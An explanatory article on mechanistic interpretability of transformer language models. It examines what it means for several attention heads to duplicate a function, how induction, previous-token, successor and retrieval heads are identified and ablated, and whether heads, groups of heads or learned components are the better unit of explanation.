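# Duplicated functions across attention heads in transformer language models, and what they mean for interpretability

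## What an attention head does, and what it means for two heads to do the same job

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, computes a score for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test case in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. The largest model in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600 heads.

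Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a model, such as attention heads, compute. Much of the work is identifying what job each head does, for example that one head copies names and another marks repeated words. But several heads in one model often do the same job, so an explanation that names only one of them may be incomplete or wrong. How serious this problem is depends on what "the same job" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least five ways.

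### The residual stream and the formula of a head

Most of the vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every head and every MLP adds its output to it. At the end of the last layer, the vector at position $i$ is therefore a plain sum:

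$$x_i^{\text{final}} = \text{embedding}_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)_i$$

The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, we can also multiply a single component's output by $W_U$ to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. The rescaling complicates this slightly, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scaling factor at its value from the actual run, which makes the contributions add up exactly.

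A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself) sets how much attention $i$ pays to $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

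The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern, and for each $i$ they sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The query, key and value vectors have length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. The residual stream is much larger, with 5,120 dimensions in the 1,600-head model, so each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of it.

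The four matrices act only in pairs. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ equals $x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$, and the output equals $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from those positions. To show how cleanly these roles separate, they imagine running a model without MLPs, saving its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. Apart from rescaling, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

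A head computes where to attend separately from what it writes, which limits what it can do. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit writes the same thing from "keep" in either case. It must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two heads could avoid this if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at".

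### Induction, in two steps

If a text contains the tokens A B, and later A again, a good guess for the next token is B. Models make this guess using a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers.

Suppose token B follows token A, and A appears again later in the text. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A and writes A's identity into the residual stream at B, in a separate subspace from B's own identity. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A forms its query from A and its keys from that subspace. The attention score is highest at B, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

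One layer is not enough, because the attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. The vector at B contains no information about A until an attention head adds it.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching"), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to ("copying"). Using random tokens rules out heads that only exploit familiar word pairs. The definition doesn't specify how the head does this, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an alternative mechanism in GPT-2. In that mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

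Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reported how closely actual heads fit their descriptions in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group took two-layer models without MLPs and replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10 points. In those models, then, "previous-token head" was a nearly full description, while "induction head" left out a fair amount of what the head did.

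Those small models often had one head of each kind, but larger models have several. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, and researchers who traced a single task through GPT-2 small found multiple copies of each type of head involved.

### Ablation, direct effect, circuit

Ablating a head means replacing its output during a run and seeing how the predictions change. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

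Zero ablation replaces a head's output with an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean and resample ablation avoid much of that problem, but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If every prompt has some name at a given position, mean ablation removes which name it was but keeps the fact that it was a name. A finding that a head "does not matter" therefore always depends on the prompts used.

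The direct effect of a head is the part of its influence on the logits that does not pass through later components. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure it by running the model normally, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end and adding the ablated version. Replacing the output in place and letting all later layers recompute gives the total effect.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the set and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

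The best-known example, and a useful one here, is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 over many such sentences. A circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, with mean ablation for everything else among the heads, reached 87% of that. (They count a path through MLPs as direct so long as it avoids other heads, which makes their direct effects a little broader than those in *Successor Heads*.)

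### Five senses of "duplicate"

Two heads may be duplicates because they have **the same attention pattern**. This similarity is the easiest to see and the easiest to over-interpret. In the Mary-and-John circuit, Name Mover Heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues fed names through each head's OV circuit and counted how often the name appeared among the top five logits. It did so more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. They also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names but lower their logits. These heads score 98% on the same test when the sign of the OV matrix is flipped. Grouping heads by attention pattern would put both kinds together, even though they have opposite effects on the correct answer.

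Induction heads show a milder form of the problem. In Olsson and colleagues' largest model, three heads score 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94 on prefix matching, the attention half of the definition, and 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69 on copying. The head that scores 0.20 on copying helps with translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers must process its output further before it becomes a prediction.

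Two heads can also do the same job in the sense of having **the same written output**, meaning that they add nearly the same vector to the residual stream at a given position. They can do this while attending to different places. If "John" occurs twice, for example, one head can copy it from the first mention and the other from the second.

Heads can also have **overlapping subspaces**, meaning that their weights allow them to read from or write to the same directions in the residual stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures this overlap from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. The measurement doesn't capture the sign of a head's effect or when the head is active. If one head adds the "Mary" direction and another subtracts it, their subspaces can overlap completely while their outputs cancel out.

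Most people who call two heads interchangeable mean that they have **the same effect on behaviour**. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the word *after* the first "John". Despite these different patterns, both kinds of head signal the position of the first "John", and later heads use that signal to keep the Name Movers from attending to "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs with a false position signal from the two groups together, the drop in performance was at least 88% as large as when they patched the later heads themselves. They did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal, so the two groups appear to play the same role, but it is not known whether they use the same mechanism.

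Whether two heads have the same effect also depends on the text. The three induction heads scored above all pass the same test on random tokens, but on real text, one repeats phrases literally, one helps to translate between English, French and German, and one picks up made-up labelling rules from examples. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can look redundant on a narrow range of the model's behaviour. This seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any claim of duplication based on one task.

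Finally, a head can be **a standby**, whose contribution matters only when another head fails. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, expecting the circuit to break, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They then looked at how the eight with the most direct influence had behaved before the knockout. Four closely resembled Name Movers, but the other four were poor duplicates by attention pattern. Two of those attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

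A standby head is easy to confuse with one that was doing the same work all along. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such arrangements to an OR gate, where either input is enough, so breaking one alone changes nothing. But patching the correct activation of either head into a run that would otherwise fail restores the behaviour, which makes each head look important. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-block model, where any one of several redundant parts can be sufficient even though each looks dispensable under ablation. Neither experiment shows whether the other head was active beforehand. Finding that out requires comparing its output before and after the ablation.

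If two heads in the same layer had identical QK and OV circuits, they would be duplicates in all of the first four senses. Otherwise, sameness in one sense is weak evidence for sameness in another. Heads with identical outputs are still not quite equivalent if they are in different layers, because the components in between can read only the earlier head's output. Removing a head may also barely affect the model's performance even if the head has no duplicate, because it may do nothing on the text in question, as with the many heads that attend mostly to the first token.

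### Three senses of "architecture bias"

Researchers sometimes attribute duplication to the architecture, meaning the network's design rather than its training data or random starting weights. This claim can be very strong or have almost no content.

The strongest effect the architecture could have is to make a function unavoidable, so that every model of this design contains it regardless of the text or seed. The softmax comes closest to doing this. It makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no position matches its query. But this requirement doesn't determine *which* token receives the spare weight.

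A more moderate claim is that the architecture makes it easy for training to produce the same function in many heads. The heads in a layer have the same shape, read the same residual stream and add their outputs independently, so if one head can learn a function, the others can too. Heads are also narrow, which may add to the duplication. Elhage and colleagues note that a single value vector can carry only a limited amount of information from one position to another, and that a model will sometimes devote another head to the same attention pattern. The two heads then have the same attention pattern but may well carry different information.

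The most direct experiment on this claim concerns induction. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could blend the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should now be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement in using earlier context that ordinary models show only with two or more layers, and two-layer models with the change showed it sooner. The design of the network therefore affects whether and when a model learns induction. The experiment was not designed to test how many heads learn it, and it used one training run per model.

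The weakest claim is that the architecture permits copies. Nothing in a head's formula prevents another head from computing the same thing, and the residual stream adds both outputs. Whether copies appear would then depend on the data and the training. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, leaned towards the data as the explanation in another comment on the induction paper. He had found induction easy to learn on synthetic text with a context of only four tokens, and suspected that the important factor is how useful induction is for the dataset. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds signs that translation models develop redundant head functions during training. This is slight evidence against the strongest claim, but it fits the other two, since a model still has to learn a function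 in training even when its architecture makes that function easy to learn.

Comparing models would help show whether a transformer's design makes a function unavoidable, makes it easy for training to find, or merely permits copies of it. An unavoidable function should appear whatever the training data and seed. If the design only makes the function easy to find, the number of copies should change when the design changes and the data stay fixed. If the design merely permits copies, the same architecture should produce them on one dataset and few or none on another. A count of induction heads in a single trained model is compatible with all three possibilities.

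## Three views of what interpretability should explain

In 2022–23 Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who first described induction heads, wrote a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Under "Confusing things" he asked why models have so many induction heads and how these heads specialise.

How induction heads specialise is partly understood. When a token has already appeared several times, followed by different tokens, an induction head has to favour some of those successors over others. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum, 2025) found that some heads favour the most recent successor, some favour the first, and others use the preceding tokens to pick the successor that is predictive.

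Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, has eleven heads that attend strongly in the induction pattern. It is harder to say why there are so many, because the answer depends on what one counts. The model might have eleven mechanisms, each with its own role, one mechanism spread over eleven heads, or several mechanisms that don't line up with heads at all. Researchers lean towards different readings, so they disagree about what an explanation of the model should be made of.

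### Heads and families of heads

Many researchers explain a model head by head, or by families of heads that do similar things. One architectural reason to do so is that heads are less arbitrary than the axes of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no natural set of axes, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Each head, however, has its own softmax and its own attention pattern, so one generally can't blend two heads with different patterns into two new ones, since each new head would need both patterns at once.

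The main argument for this head view, however, is empirical. The same roles turn up in model after model, and researchers can test them by intervening. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction, and Wang and colleagues for the Mary-and-John task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, applies one procedure to several open models. For each head, Xu divides the attention paid to the position a role requires by the average attention paid to other positions. At the cutoff ratio of 50, a head puts roughly a sixth of its attention on one token in a 256-token sequence. Xu then zeroes the outputs of all heads above the cutoff together and compares the damage with that from removing equally many random heads in the same layers.

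Each test sequence consists of random tokens in which A B appears once and A appears again at the end. The table gives the share of sequences that each of three models correctly completes with B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

| Model | Induction heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
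| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing the induction heads eliminates nearly all of the behaviour, but there was little of it before. OLMo 1B completed 20 of 2,000 sequences correctly before the ablation and one afterwards. The controls are also unreliable. In OLMoE, removing random heads cut accuracy by almost three quarters. When Xu repeated a control of this kind on Pythia 1B with eight more random draws, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. The evidence from ordinary web text is more reassuring. At positions where induction could help, removing OLMoE's four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones. Xu's evidence is stronger for the claim that induction heads recur across models than for the claim that these few heads alone produce the behaviour.

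Even if a head matters for induction, it may do other things too. Two researchers disagreed about this in the comments on a forum post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. One thought that induction described what these heads do on some text, but that they also did an unknown amount of something else. The other, who writes as one of the people behind the framework paper, replied, "I think most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads". This view was based on informal evidence from looking at the heads' behaviour on many random examples. The same commenter thought previous-token heads were an even clearer case.

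Part of the disagreement was about what counts as doing several things. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron a golden retriever detector, and it turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds. The neuron still has one function, which the researcher mislabelled. The defender thought the sceptic's evidence corrected the label in this way. That evidence came from causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this method to a two-layer model and helps establish which components matter, but does not fully explain them in terms a human can understand.

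The sceptic eventually agreed that the scrubbing results did not bear on the question, which leaves it open. *Some common confusion about induction heads* says the standard mechanism may be the best short description of these heads, but it also leaves open whether that mechanism is mostly right or describes only a small part of what they do.

The defender expected important roles to get a head mostly to themselves if the model has enough capacity, though less important ones might be mixed together. The defender thought a head with one strong role and some weak ones was good enough for much circuit analysis, because the weak roles would interfere only mildly.

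### Groups of heads and shared subspaces

Other explanations assign a function to several heads jointly. Wang and colleagues described their 26 heads as seven groups, and Xu removed induction heads together. Researchers more often use this group view than explicitly defend it, but the fact that the residual stream adds up the heads' outputs is a good argument for it.

Suppose a later component reads only some directions of the stream, and let $P$ be the projection onto those directions. After a layer of heads has written to position $i$, the component receives

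$$P\Big(x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i\Big) = P x_i + \sum_h P\,h(x)_i$$

A later component receives only the sum of what the heads write. If one head wrote more and another wrote less, but the sum stayed the same, the later component could not respond to the change. The question of which head supplied the information may therefore have no single answer. Heads in different layers can also contribute to the same sum because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in a subspace until a layer deletes it.

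Xu's smallest model, with 51 million parameters, learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a story. In one training run, four heads in the first layer did most of the retrieval. Removing all four together cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing each one alone left it at 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%. The four separate losses add up to about 37 percentage points, compared with 69 for the joint removal, so a study of single heads would have missed almost half of the effect.

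Xu concludes that none of the four heads is sufficient on its own, but testing that would require removing three heads at a time. Removing one head at a time does show that the heads' contributions overlap and that one head clearly matters more than the rest.

Pythia 410M shows a similar spread over more heads. Removing three heads cut accuracy on the induction test from 3.7% to 0.85%, removing eight cut it to 0.10%, and removing all eleven cut it to zero.

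The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) nearly summarizes the group view. Of 1,088 heads across the models the paper covers, 100 attended to the answer in the standard induction pattern, and these were concentrated in what it calls a universal core. The paper assigned roles using inputs from the induction task itself. Other researchers look for communities of heads, or for a single subspace that induction heads share.

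### Components learned from the model

Some researchers doubt that heads are the right starting point, even in groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has a section titled "Networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components". It argues that heads are no better units than neurons, because both can be polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. The review has 29 authors, including Nanda, and individual authors may not fully agree with its synthesis.

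Elhage and colleagues thought that the easiest version of a computation to understand would probably differ from the most efficient one, and they used this to argue for looking at heads separately. The usual formula stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is fast. They rewrote it as a sum with one term per head. People who favour learned components extend this reasoning to the heads themselves. Engineers fix the number and width of the heads before training, and nothing guarantees that a model will learn one function per head. It might spread one function over several heads and hold several functions in one, which researchers call attention-head superposition. The units would then have to be learned from the model's activations or weights.

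By Xu's ratio, the strongest pattern in one of Pythia 410M's eleven induction heads is attention to the first token, at 287. The head also scores 124 for induction, and removing it alone halves the model's induction accuracy. Anyone who labelled heads by their strongest pattern would have left it out of the induction family. This is a problem for a scheme with one label per head, but a defender of the head view could give this head two labels. Heads would look like the wrong unit only if many of them had several roles that had little to do with each other.

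A function spread across several heads is not by itself evidence for superposition. A commenter on the forum post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* pointed out that a solution can fail to line up with heads without squeezing in extra functions: "You might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing!" The comment is too general to settle whether any particular case is superposition.

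### Four disputed points

The best unit of explanation depends partly on whether the architecture causes duplication. If a model needs eleven induction heads only because each is too narrow to do the whole job, the boundaries between them are an accident of design, which would favour groups of heads or learned components as the unit. One could test this by retraining the model on the same text with wider heads. Finding fewer induction heads as the heads widened would suggest that the boundaries are accidental, while a stable number, with each head keeping its specialized role, would support treating individual heads as the unit.

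*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) hints that a model's design affects duplication. It examines a 192-head model in which the heads of a layer compute their keys and values from one shared, compressed vector. All five induction heads were in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several layers. The paper hypothesizes that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer. Because the model still had five of them, the compression may affect where the copies are more than whether they exist.

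The views also differ on whether similar heads are interchangeable. If any head in a group can replace any other across varied text, the group is the natural unit to explain. If each head fails on a different kind of text, each needs its own, more precise description. If heads share one role but differ in several unrelated ones, it makes sense to look for components that separate the roles.

*One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* gives a small example of similar heads that aren't interchangeable. The task is to predict the fourth character of a string from the first three. The answer depends on the first two characters together, and knowing only one of them gives a 50% chance of predicting it correctly. If the string starts with A, one head attends to the second character and writes the answer. If the string starts with B, that head attends to the B instead.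 A second head can handle the strings that start with B. Both heads read the second character and write an answer, but neither helps with the other's half of the strings.

Researchers usually test such claims by ablation, but they disagree about how much it reveals. The head view would gain support if the effects of removing heads one at a time, measured on varied text, added up to the effect of removing them together. The effects for Xu's four retrieval heads do not add up, which favours the group view, though in other cases self-repair by later components could produce the same pattern. The learned-component view would gain support if removing a head damaged several unrelated behaviours but removing one learned part of its output damaged only one.

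A head's attention pattern doesn't reliably show whether removing the head will harm the model's predictions. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tracked attention patterns and the effects of removal during training, and found mismatches in both directions. Early in the training of OLMo 1B, the heads it classes as first-token heads had almost no preference for the first token, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched controls. Early in the training of Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads already had a clear attention pattern, but removing them did not harm predictions.

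It is still an open question whether other units, such as groups or subspaces, explain more than individual heads do. A fair comparison would need to use a wide range of text. One commenter in the skip-trigram thread, who had studied arithmetic at Anthropic, found components that seemed to have clear roles, but many of them mainly did other things on ordinary text. Groups or subspaces would be the better units if they predicted the model's behaviour on such text more accurately than a list of heads did, with no more parts.

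Learned components would be the best units to explain if a few of them could replace many heads, preserve the model's predictions, and reappear when researchers learned them again from different text. The last condition is hard to meet because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, the components current methods find depend on the dataset. An early attempt by Anthropic's interpretability team, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, found learned heads that appeared to perform induction, though the team called the results "somewhat messy". If better methods mostly recovered the original heads one by one, that would be strong evidence for the head view.

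## Which functions recur across heads, layers and training runs

The number of induction heads found in a model can vary greatly with the rule for which heads qualify. Most researchers test heads on made-up text, because with random tokens they know in advance where a head with a given role should attend.

### How a head gets its label

Xu's test sequences contain A B once and end in a second A. Each type of head should attend from that final A to a different target. An induction head should attend to B, a duplicate-token head to the first A, a previous-token head to the token before the final A, a self head to the final A, a first-token head to the start of the sequence, and a local head to the tokens two to five places back.

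Xu calls the ratio of attention on the target to average attention elsewhere the head's selectivity. If a head puts a share $a$ of its attention on one target in a 256-token sequence, the remaining $1-a$ falls on 255 other positions, so

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/255}$$

A head that puts 20% of its attention on B leaves 80% for the other 255 positions, or about 0.31% each, which gives a ratio of about 64. Xu assigns each head the role with its highest ratio, as long as that ratio is at least 30. Reaching 30 takes about 10.5% of the head's attention. To select heads for ablation, Xu uses stricter cutoffs of 50 for induction heads (16% of attention) and 100 for previous-token heads (28%). (Xu's printed formula divides by a fixed 1/255 instead. No ratio could then exceed 255, and many of the reported ones do.)

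The ratio exaggerates differences between heads that are already very focused. The most selective previous-token heads in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M have ratios of 81,792 and 23,634, but they put roughly 99.7% and 98.9% of their attention on the previous token.

Xu repeated the induction test with randomly chosen targets in place of B to see what ratios chance produces. In Pythia 1B, 99% of these ratios were below about 2, so a ratio of 30 is very unlikely to be noise. A head's label can still depend on the position in the sequence at which Xu measured it. When Xu relabelled the top-ranked heads at five positions in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, 11 of 14 self heads and 7 of 9 previous-token heads kept the same label at all five.

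Other researchers use slightly different tests for the same role. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a string of 50 random tokens and average the attention from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. A head that attends only when two or more tokens in a row have matched could score well on this test but fail Xu's, where only A repeats.

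### The common roles and their numbers

Xu looked first at heads whose output varies with the text. For each head, Xu collected the vectors it produced at the final A across 2,000 sequences and measured how many directions they covered. If $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction $i$, the measure is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie along one direction and rises as they spread over more. Summing each head's excess over 1 across training checkpoints ranks the heads without labels. The table shows the roles of the top-ranked heads in three models.

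| Role | GPT-2-style 124M (top 30 of 144) | Pythia 160M (top 30 of 144) | Pythia 410M (top 80 of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Self | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| First-token | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| No ratio above 30 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

(The last column adds up to 79, because Xu's breakdown leaves one head out.)

The table doesn't list every head that performs a given function, because the ranking favours heads with varied output and each head gets only one label. For example, it lists one induction head in Pythia 410M, but eleven heads pass the cutoff of 50 when Xu screens all 384 for induction and ignores their other roles.

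Xu also observes that 17 to 19% of the heads in these three models have an identifiable role. Much of this agreement comes from how many top-ranked heads Xu selected. Xu took 30 heads out of 144 and 80 out of 384, which are both 20.8%. The share could not have been higher than that, and it came close because most top-ranked heads have a label. Separately, the share of heads with an induction ratio above chance is 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of one family and similar scale.

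Xu screened every head in the three larger models for each role. The first-token figures come from a companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026).

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Previous-token heads (ratio ≥ 100) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Induction heads (ratio ≥ 50) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| First-token heads (ratio ≥ 30) | 58% | 81% | 76% |

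Previous-token heads are mostly in the first four layers. The strongest one is also there in Pythia 1B, in layer 3, but it is in layer 11 in OLMo and layer 8 in OLMoE. These models have 16 layers, numbered from 0. Xu found exactly one extremely selective previous-token head in each of the three smaller models, alongside many weaker ones, and suggests that this is a regularity of the architecture. The larger models fit this pattern less well. Pythia 1B has two heads with ratios above a million. In OLMoE, the three most selective heads put about 95%, 90% and 89% of their attention on the previous token, so no single head stands out.

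Induction depends on previous-token heads, as the two-step mechanism predicts. When Xu removed the eight or nine previous-token heads, accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower accuracy in Pythia 1B or OLMo, but it cut accuracy in OLMoE from 4.8% to 1.3%, so the result there is less specific to previous-token heads. Xu's control figures are also identical to the control figures for the induction heads. This would be surprising if the control were matched to the previous-token heads, because it would have removed more heads, from partly different layers.

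Every model Xu tested has induction heads. Most of the sets Xu ablated contain three to six, with Pythia 410M's eleven as the exception. The number depends on the cutoff ratio more in some models than in others. Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 30 raises the count in Pythia 1B from three to six, but removing the first three already eliminates 94% of the model's accuracy on the test, and removing all six eliminates 99%. In OLMoE, both cutoffs select the same four heads. In OLMo, removing the two heads with ratios above 100 does as much damage as removing all those above 30. The induction heads are spread over the early and middle layers, with one as late as layer 12 in both OLMo and OLMoE.

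The heads that perform induction can change even within one training run. Xu applied the test to ten checkpoints of each of the three larger models and compared the first induction heads to form with the final ones. Only about a third of all the heads in the two sets appeared in both. OLMo kept all of its early induction heads and gained others later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training, while other heads began performing induction. In the 124-million-parameter model, the same five heads still passed the induction cutoff after Xu continued its training on a different collection of web text. This was a fairly mild test, because both collections were English web text and the extra training was short.

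Duplicate-token heads are harder to count because Xu's breakdown of top-ranked heads has no row for them. They are part of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also describes former induction heads that came to attend to the first A instead of B. Removing these heads still harmed induction, whereas removing former induction heads that had become first-token heads did not. Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is itself a step in induction. If this is right, a search for heads that attend to B will miss some heads that induction relies on.

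Self heads are among the most common in the three smaller models, and each of the larger ones had at least 30 heads with a self ratio above 30 at some point in training. A self head applies its OV circuit to the vector at its own position and moves no information between positions, so it acts a little like a narrow, linear MLP. The evidence for this role is mostly the attention pattern, so it is unclear whether the many self heads in a model do similar work or merely attend to the same place. Local heads also lack a row in Xu's breakdown. The test is harder for them to pass because Xu averages attention over four positions, so a local head needs about a third of its total attention on those four to reach a ratio of 30.

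First-token heads are the most common type in the larger models, probably because a head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. Xu found none in layers 0 and 1 of the three larger models at any checkpoint. First-token heads appeared first around the middle of the network and then spread outwards. Their share ranges from about a fifth of the heads in the 124-million-parameter model to four fifths in OLMo. This is also the only role that no head dropped during training. OLMo went from 11 strong first-token heads to 202.

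### Roles that need a different test

Some functions do not correspond to a fixed place in the sequence, so researchers identify them by what a head writes or what effect it has.

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". *Successor Heads* tests for this from the weights alone, ignoring where the head attends. It passes a token through the embedding, the first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then checks whether the token's successor scores higher than any other token of the same type. A head counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences.

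Researchers found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The function clearly recurs across models, but the researchers report the score of only the best head in each, so it is less clear how often one model has several heads for it. In Pythia 1.4B, succession accounted for 38% of the reduction in loss that the best successor head produced on ordinary text. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers larger than a number already in the text.

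Retrieval heads copy information out of a long text. The standard test hides a sentence, the "needle", in thousands of words of unrelated material and asks the model a question about that sentence. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token in its answer, the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the needle. The head's score is the share of the answer that it copies. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a procedure in which heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads, so their number depends on the threshold.

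*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that models adapted from the same base model keep its retrieval heads, even after further training on longer texts or for chat. This does not show that retraining the base model from scratch would produce the same heads. The paper's retrieval score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score can miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text.

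Function-vector heads carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might give several words with their opposites and then a new word. Averaging the outputs of a few heads over many such prompts and adding the averages together gives a vector. Inserting that vector into a run without useful examples can make the model produce opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) built such vectors from the ten heads with the largest effect in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Most of these heads were in the early-middle layers. The paper chose the number ten, so it is not a count of all such heads in the model.

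### Similar by one test, different by another

The ten GPT-J heads attended much like induction heads on the example prompts, but some of them did not on other text with repeated tokens. It is therefore unclear whether function-vector heads are just induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models an induction score and a function-vector score. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score came from the test with 50 repeated tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in prompts with ten examples of a task, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

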